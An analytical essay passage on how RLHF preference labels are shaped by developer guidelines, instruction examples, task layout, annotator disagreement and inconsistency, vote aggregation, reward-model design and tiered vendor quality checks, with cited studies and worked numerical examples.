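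Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and OpenAI's screening fits that description. Anthropic's early RLHF work in 2022 is closer to evidence, because Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. But Anthropic also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which diluted the workers' judgment with its own. Coyne calls this self-defeat, meaning that one part of a pipeline undermines the purpose of another.

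Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for customers, contain a similar conflict. The opening tells annotators that the project is meant to discover which responses people prefer, and why, but the workflow tells them to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. An annotator who would rather have an accurate answer than a helpful one can follow that order or report their own preference, but not both. Mercor does require annotators to explain such trade-offs in writing, so a client who reads the explanations could find out where annotators' preferences differed from the required order.

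Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. OpenAI told annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying by whose standards. Some may have applied what they took to be company policy, others their own convictions, and others what they imagined most people think. The resulting labels measure several different things, much as they do when annotators have to guess a chatbot's purpose. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators often disagree, which is plausible but untested.

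A developer also risks misattribution if it presents labels as independent human judgments when it has controlled them closely. This can make the developer look less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is. The field's usual name for the data, "human preferences", encourages that impression. For most of the guidelines above, extension is the more accurate description.

Coyne recommends extension for style, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. For factual accuracy, Coyne would rely on experts, and for offensiveness, on evidence about a community's standards. Coyne would give a representative group authority over politically controversial questions, because reasonable people disagree about them and the outcome affects all of them. xAI appears to have done nearly the reverse. But no vendor project described so far has recruited a representative sample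 of annotators, so other developers don't meet that standard either. Coyne's remedy, a separate pipeline for each kind of question, would cost more. Coyne acknowledges that it would also leave open how to weigh the results when, say, style and accuracy conflict.

The scheme assumes two parties, a developer and its annotators, but commercial annotation often adds a third, the vendor. By Anthropic's account, an annotator who followed Surge's website list was applying Surge's judgment rather than Anthropic's. Checking labels against the developer's own answers would reveal the vendor's influence only if the developer's reviewers disagreed with the vendor's rules.

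### How examples and layout change the labels

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels and, through them, a model's behaviour. In 2026 Coyne still listed the effect of instructions on annotators as an open question. The best experiments come from related tasks and show that a client can steer annotators without stating any preference.

One way clients can influence annotators' work is through the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets that researchers had built by paying crowd workers to write test items, mostly questions, for language models. Each set of instructions contained a handful of examples, and on average 73 per cent of the examples shared one simple word pattern. About 60 per cent of the items workers wrote had the same pattern. In one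 dataset about the duration of events, all three examples began "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the questions in the test set. Workers could as easily have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

That comparison alone can't prove that the examples were responsible, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. The share of duration questions that used "how long" rose from 38 per cent without examples to 68 per cent with them. On the other task, the pattern "what is the name" rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Ten people is a tiny sample, but both rises are large.

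The habit also affected models. When the researchers trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models scored on average about a quarter lower on questions that didn't. Larger models scored only 8 per cent lower. Current models are far larger than either, so wording may mislead them less easily. The finding applies most directly to annotators who write prompts, model answers or rubrics. Annotators who choose between two finished answers have less room to imitate, although Surge's paired examples could still teach them to react to the words "how do I" more than to the danger.

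The layout of a task matters even when the instructions are identical. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial and definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts:

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
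| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labeled offensive therefore varied by up to seven percentage points between layouts, even though the tweets were the same. The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They cite survey evidence that people settle for good-enough answers to save effort. This might explain the low figures, but the experiment didn't test it. Fatigue may explain why annotators labeled fewer tweets offensive when they did that task after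 a full round of judging hate speech.

The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The layout had a modest effect on accuracy. Against test labels pooled from all five layouts, the models for offensive language scored between 77 and 80 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. But the model trained on single-screen labels made noticeably different predictions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its predictions agreed with the other four models' at 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90.

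A seven-point shift could matter for RLHF. If a layout changed a preference comparison by that much, an even split would become 57/43, a score gap of 0.28. At the idealised optimum of reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, the favoured answer would become about 17 times as likely as its rival. Labelling tweets is not the same as comparing chatbot answers, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Still, both OpenAI and NVIDIA had annotators score each answer separately before ranking them, and NVIDIA required the ranking to be consistent with those scores. Ticking a box for repetition, for example, reminds annotators of that flaw just before they rank the answers.

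Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. People answer differently when asked whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them, and questions of opinion are more vulnerable to these effects than questions of fact. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) applies this research to annotation projects. It recommends showing definitions on the screen, avoiding ambiguous terms and questions that ask two things at once, testing instructions on a few people first, and randomising the order of items. OpenAI's request for a single ranking on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness combines three questions, and an 83-page manual is hard to keep on the screen. According to Eckman and colleagues, projects commonly send annotators a PDF without a chance to ask questions, start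 production immediately and check quality afterwards.

Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. Swapping in synonyms made little difference, but rearranging the clauses moved the model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) varied the structure of the task, the number of items per prompt, the choice of model and whether the model had to state its confidence. It treats the resulting differences as a separate source of uncertainty, which it calls instrument uncertainty.

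## How much do annotators disagree, with each other and with themselves?

Two annotators who follow the same guidelines and see the same screen still often pick different answers. Outsiders rarely see this disagreement because many public datasets have only one annotator per comparison or contain only the combined verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual labels for two datasets where several people had judged each pair.

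MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, contains 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each, who scored every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. NVIDIA's original release left out the pairs annotators disagreed on most. Researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators disputed 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. On 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

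Agreement rates depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time and opposite verdicts 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, one person saw a tie and the other preferred one of the ideas. A vendor could truthfully report 44 per cent agreement, or 90 per cent if it counted only opposite verdicts as disagreement.

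The rates also depend on how hard the choice is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56 per cent of the time, and were more consistent when the arguments differed more in quality. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people recruited online agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators 63 per cent of the time.

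### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
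| Format | Numbered points or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
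| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance or refusal | Help with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so RLHF's well-known bias towards long answers is an average across annotators, many of whom prefer short ones. Errors play a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements, and the researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. That seems broadly right, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. When one answer is seven times as long as the other, they could easily attribute the disagreement to length even if the annotators had other reasons.

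Annotators' traits do little to predict their judgments. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. The content of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and educated, male or liberal annotators lower ones. The design limited how much traits could explain, because the requests ranged from innocent to appalling and most of the variation was between requests. Still, a vendor that balances its workforce by age, sex and politics controls only a small part of the disagreement.

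People in the same country also disagree about which answers are better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in many countries, often on controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person. But participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset can't show how often two people disagree about the same answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta gave fixed sets of answers to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The answers to each everyday request leaned towards opposite values, such as secular and traditional ones. In all five countries, a substantial share of people favoured each side.

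The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the human scores. This matters for annotation because developers usually sample the answers that annotators compare from such models. When writing to a model about a loss, some users would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer is secular, annotators may agree perfectly, and the developer won't learn from their choices what the religious users wanted.

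Meta's researchers found a simple remedy. They asked one model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional option from 15 to 60 per cent. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts. In an experiment where an AI judge supplied the labels, ordinary training methods could teach a model any of the tested values from the more varied answers, but almost none from the usual kind. A developer can therefore produce agreement without instructing annotators, just by showing them similar answers.

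Developers can also generate comparisons without annotators. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned responses from a representative international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons for 20 countries. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on these comparisons to be more representative of their national values. The method preserves differences within each country, but it relies on machine predictions of which chatbot answer a survey respondent would have liked.

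### How training settles a disagreement

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so training has to turn conflicting labels into a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory, when there is *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or reading of the guidelines. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals.

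This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose we add a third answer, C, to the two for the panicking presenter, sympathetic A and brisk B. C repeats B's advice and scolds the user for leaving it so late. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 strongly dislike being comforted and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
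| A (sympathetic) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (brisk) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (scolding) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest average. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model would predict that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. At the idealised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the language model would give B, the brisk answer, about 20 times as often as A, the sympathetic one. Without C, A's score would have been 0.41 higher than B's. The developer's decision to include C, which no annotator ranked first, therefore changes which answer scores highest.

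Voting theorists have long known that Borda can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. The proof for reward models assumes unlimited data, complete freedom in assigning scores, and an equal chance of comparing any two answers. None of these assumptions holds in practice. A chatbot has endless possible answers, annotators see only a handful of them, and the model changes while the developer collects data. The theorem therefore identifies one way pooling can go wrong, but it can't predict what a particular reward model will do.

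Pooling also ignores how much an answer matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented figures, that mentioning the grant makes the answer one point worse for each of 80 students and 50 points better for each of the other 20. The average benefit is 9.2 points per student, but the labels still go 80 to 20 against mentioning it, which gives a score gap of 1.4 in the wrong direction.

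They also prove that no training method that sees only people's choices can always recover the average benefit. But they found that the ranking does match the average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random scatter to every answer. Ordinary carelessness often has this effect, while differences in values usually don't.

Annotators can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. If the 60 annotators who like sympathy pretended to prefer the scolding answer to the brisk one, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Paid annotators seldom know enough about the other labels to try this, though a group with a political cause might.

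### Asking the same person again

The voting analogy assumes that annotators have preferences to vote with. One way to check is to show people the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study where people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of cases, with 74 per cent agreement when they had originally called it "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Because of this, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

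Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but inconsistency like this would limit how accurately a reward model could predict a person's labels. Leaving ties aside, suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently. They make the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Even a perfect model of that person's taste would then correctly predict only 80 per cent of their labels. A developer that treated every wrong prediction as a flaw in the reward model would be trying to fix errors caused by the annotator's inconsistency.

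Written reasons don't prove that a preference exists either. *Aligning to Illusions* had people choose between two chatbot answers, then secretly swapped their choice in 200 trials and asked them to justify it. Some participants didn't notice and defended the answer they had rejected. Others reported nothing odd but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have kept some memory of it. NVIDIA's requirement that annotators justify each verdict may still make them think harder.

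### Responses that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have put great effort into combining preferences but very little into checking that labels are preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 report that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave almost random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness.

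To look for the same thing in AI feedback, the researchers used PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same person had rated several similar items. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this definition, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person was scoring two different answers and might have liked one more. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers considered one request more harmful. By the counts in their appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps came from people who rated that request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers had expected.

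Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20 per cent. A check on a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs gave 55 per cent, and they don't explain why this differs from the overall rate. PRISM participants rated up to four different answers to each opening prompt. If the larger pool includes those ratings, the 55 per cent mainly reflects people preferring some answers to others.

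The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. In these pairs, 29 per cent of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two versions, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One pair consisted of two differently worded requests for how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so the wording tended to shift ratings in the same direction. The second version mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded like ordinary engineering. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to rate dangerous requests as less harmful when they are worded blandly.

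#### Four kinds of response

The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given very different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but has to answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
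| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | Agreement with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

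The distinction between the first two kinds matters because a constructed preference still carries some information. Someone who sometimes finds the Kanye West answer balanced and sometimes finds it evasive is responding to real features of it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the scores for the greeting carry no information about values, which is plausible. But PRISM participants scored opening answers alongside others, using a slider that hid the numbers, so the same greeting could score low beside a warmer one and high beside a broken one. If so, the scores would be useless as absolute ratings, but each person's ranking of the answers could still be meaningful.

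The researchers selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the 57 per cent share of non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The sorting also relied on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content as evidence. They also counted an accurate answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, as a non-attitude because one person scored it 89 and 15. People generally prefer accurate answers, so a slip or a misreading seems at least as likely.

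Asking annotators the same question twice won't reveal that they are judging different things. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who always takes it to mean "comforting" will both give consistent answers. To find such differences, the researchers suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same item.

#### Less consistent annotators and harm

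Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms doesn't cancel out the way random inconsistency mostly would in a large dataset, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a vendor couldn't screen for it when recruiting.

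This analysis measured inconsistency differently, without repeating questions. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied in random groups of the same size. A low ratio counts as consistent.

But ratings within a theme ought to vary, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with requests at different levels of harm. Someone who rates every request about child abuse near 100 and every request about privacy near 20 gets a low ratio, while someone who weighs the details of each request gets a ratio closer to 1 and so looks less consistent. The 13-point gap might therefore be between people who rate by topic and people who rate each request on its details. If so, removing the second group would make the data worse.

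The paper's headline result is that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, but its appendix supports a figure of about 11 per cent. In simulated panels of five people, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when the panel came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure presumably combines the two, for a total of 28 requests, but only the 17 changed because the less consistent half was filtered out. That is still a substantial effect for a filter that sounds politically neutral, and the filter would tend to make the resulting data stricter.

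#### Would a better noise model be enough?

Even if these findings are correct, the four categories may be unnecessary. Extended versions of the Bradley-Terry model already account for differences in how reliable annotators are and how hard items are to judge. Perhaps these models can explain all the inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues make two replies. One is that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction. This is rather weak, because a model can also estimate how lenient each annotator is. The stronger reply is that the four kinds of response need different treatments, and a single scale of noise can't distinguish a label with no information from one that depends on the wording. The main obstacle to separating the four kinds, though, is the data. With one label per person per pair, someone with no preference can look exactly like someone with a firm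 minority view, and no formula can reliably tell them apart.

Repeating items would help, and the researchers suggest doing so for 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Liu and colleagues calculate that repeats can reveal more about an annotator's effort than comparison with an expert, if attentive people rarely change their minds. The three-day retest casts some doubt on that condition, at least for slight preferences.

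Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting labels would improve a model.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Standard reward models are poor at recognising when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict combined helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was still 1.22 on disputed pairs, compared with 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied.

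Training reward models on every label instead of the majority verdict made them less decisive about agreed and disputed pairs alike. On agreed pairs in MultiPref, the average probability given to the preferred answer fell from 79 to 67 per cent, but the model was no better at identifying disputed pairs. Language models used as judges also fail to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. One declared a winner in 74 per cent of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones.

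An alternative is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on the two sets mixed together, with no labels to distinguish them, then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The best of the new models did so 13 per cent of the time, though it was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66 per cent compared with 68.

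That improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer some annotators would hate got a low score even if others loved it. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same model chose the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time, more often than the standard model did. Predicting the disagreement was useful only because the researchers had also chosen to favour the judgement of the most critical annotators. That choice is sensible for jailbreaks, but for the panicking presenter it might favour a bland answer that nobody hates.

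Zhang, Wang and colleagues built improved reward models that also learn from ties and from the strength of each preference. They tested how often a model ranked a randomly chosen disputed pair of answers as more divisive than an agreed one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Standard reward models were right 40 to 49 per cent of the time, and the new ones 58 to 65 per cent. The new models predicted which answer people chose about as accurately as the standard ones. They could flag some divisive pairs for closer attention but would miss many others.

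Another option is to give each person their own model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had them talk to four models without telling them which was which. People preferred a model fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings to a generic model and to one given a description of them, but it was only marginally better than a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings. Individual tastes may differ less than the disagreement rates suggest, or there may have been too little data from each person. The median PRISM participant had supplied 19 comparisons, and might have judged some of them differently on another day.

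## How do tiered quality checks decide which judgments survive?

Vendors and developers remove much of the disagreement between annotators before it reaches a reward model. They use tiered review, in which one layer of workers checks, corrects or rejects the work of the layer below, along with tests and statistical filters. A full sequence starts with an entry test and training tasks, followed by gold questions, a reviewer, an auditor, the client's own inspection and a filter on the delivered data. Few projects document all of these stages. The documentation for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, a series that began in 2023, covers more of them than most.

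### Entry tests and training tasks

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how about 200 Americans qualified to work on the first dataset through Scale AI. Candidates began with preliminary assignments, including an assessment of their English. Those who passed took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. An annotator at a large, unnamed company describes a similar process in The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025). The company paid US$350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding, which included a video, long documents on how to rate answers, and an online assessment.

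Such tests keep out people who write poor English or haven't read the guidelines. But a test made of preference comparisons also needs an answer key, which has to contain somebody's preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used its own researchers' preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists two criteria besides agreement with the researchers. The researchers scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI wanted a team that could together cover many groups, but it couldn't legally hire by demographic traits. The researchers then made the final selection subjectively, from anonymised results.

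Suppose a test contains 20 comparisons, six of which depend on tone, and the researchers prefer the sympathetic answer in all six. A candidate who always prefers the brisk answer but agrees with the researchers on everything else scores 14 out of 20. That is 70 per cent, below OpenAI's 75 per cent cutoff, even though the candidate made no factual mistake. OpenAI's cutoffs were flexible, so it might have hired this person anyway. A strict cutoff would exclude people who like brisk answers before labeling began, and measuring disagreement among the remaining labelers could not reveal their absence.

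### Gold questions

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two standard criteria for screening annotators: how much they agree with each other and how much they agree with experts. A vendor can keep applying the second criterion throughout a project by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers it has fixed in advance.

Tiered quality checks work well when one answer is clearly better. In an example from NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer names Spain, the correct winner, but gets the date and the city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The first is better because it answers the user's question correctly, but an annotator who only counted mistakes would choose the second.

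The two answers to the panicking presenter would make a bad gold question. If the vendor fixed the sympathetic answer as correct, every annotator who sincerely prefers the brisk one would fail, along with some who weren't paying attention. Annotators who find out they failed would also learn which answer to give next time.

When OpenAI bought comparisons of model-written text from Scale AI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), it supplied instructions and about 100 comparisons that its researchers had made. Many pairs contained very similar texts and had no clear right answer, and the paper notes that low agreement complicated Scale AI's quality control. If a vendor restricts its gold questions to clear cases, it learns little about how annotators handle close ones.

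### Reviewers, auditors and consensus meetings

Other workers then review the finished label. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. At the company described in The Spinoff, every task went through a review and an audit before reaching an anonymous client. The company tracked the scores reviewers gave annotators and threatened to remove annotators from projects if their scores fell too low. This gives annotators a reason to predict the reviewer's opinion as well as form their own.

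It helps if annotators can contest a review, because an appeal gives them a chance to explain an unpopular label. The vendor Translated, which supplied the multilingual labels for HelpSteer3-Preference, has a formal process for appealing bad reviews and ratings, according to Wang and colleagues. Scale AI has a hotline for anonymous concerns and support staff who handle pay disputes. Neither arrangement guarantees that an unpopular label will stand.

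GlobalLogic, which supplies Google's raters, has used meetings to settle disagreements between them. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers. One rater said the company gave the same case to several people and called a consensus meeting if their ratings didn't match. In these meetings, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group.

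Only one rater described the bullying, so it isn't clear how common it is. But even polite meetings can change the data a great deal. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the sympathetic answer and two raters, picked at random, judge each item. They will disagree 42 per cent of the time, but once they settle their disagreements, the records will show perfect agreement. The brisk answer will get only 9 per cent of the final labels if the rater who prefers sympathy always wins the argument, and 51 per cent if the other rater always wins.

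Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these meetings affect how Google judges its models but don't train them directly. They could still influence which version Google releases.

Reviewers sometimes enforce the opinions of other annotators. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion dataset to HelpSteer3-Preference, one group of annotators wrote feedback on a model's responses and a separate group edited the responses to follow it. Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and made the changes they themselves thought were needed. Annotators later redid these tasks so that the edits followed the feedback.

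NVIDIA kept the first versions and paired them with the corrected ones to train a model to tell good edits from bad. The bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were following their own opinions and that deleting text is easier than writing it. Some editors may also have sincerely thought the responses were too long. If so, the model was still trained on their opinion, but as an example of what to avoid.

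### What the client accepts

After the vendor delivers the labels, the client inspects them. NVIDIA ran its own checks on the first HelpSteer dataset after Scale AI had finished, and 37,120 samples remained. If a client pays only for accepted work, as Anthropic's template contract allows, the vendor has a strong incentive to deliver work that the client's inspectors will approve.

A client's researchers can check preference comparisons by judging a sample themselves, as OpenAI did for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where annotators compared summaries. The annotators agreed with the researchers about 73 per cent of the time, and with each other 72 per cent of the time. On items that enough annotators had judged, taking the majority verdict of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Leaving out the workers with lower agreement rates didn't help.

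OpenAI didn't demand 75 per cent agreement, but if it had, the individual labels would have failed and the majority verdicts of the same people would have passed. A vendor can therefore meet such a threshold by outvoting dissenters, without anyone judging more carefully. This improves the labels when the dissenters are wrong, as it probably often did for summaries, which can misstate the original text.

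A client can also test the finished model, but this is a weak check if the testers come from the same pool as the annotators who trained it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous". High ratings would show that the model had learned what Scale AI's annotators liked, but not that their judgments matched what OpenAI wanted. For example, if every annotator had passed a test that favoured sympathy, the same people would approve a model that is too sympathetic.

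### Filtering after delivery

The last stage is statistical. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators' verdicts run from −3 to 3, and negative numbers favour Response 1. NVIDIA keeps the three verdicts closest to one another and discards the pair of responses if those three span more than two points. This rule removed the two votes for the blunt answer. NVIDIA also discards any pair that even one annotator marked "Neither response is valid".

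The reason for dropping outliers appears in the companion dataset. When researchers inspected early feedback, they found that outliers "tend to be mistaken", such as an annotator who finds a response slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful. A mistake is plausible when the response contains a factual claim, though the outlier could be the only one who looked it up. It is much less plausible when annotators are choosing between a sympathetic response and a brisk one.

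Suppose 70 per cent of people strongly prefer answer A and 30 per cent strongly prefer answer B. With five annotators, at least three must be on the same side, so the filter keeps three of them and every item survives. B wins when three or more of the five prefer it, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With three annotators, a single dissenter puts the verdicts too far apart, so only unanimous items survive. All three prefer A 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and B 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), so 37 per cent of items survive, and B wins 7 per cent of those.

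| Annotators per item | Items that survive | Share B wins | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no filter | 100% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Five | 100% | 16% | 1.64 |
| Four | 74% | 11% | 2.05 |
| Three | 37% | 7% | 2.54 |

The annotators' preferences stayed the same in this example, but the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula tripled between the first row and the last. The gap also depends on the number of annotators per item, which is largely a budget decision. Four annotators produce a larger gap than five, because the pipeline deletes two-two splits but counts three-two splits as wins.

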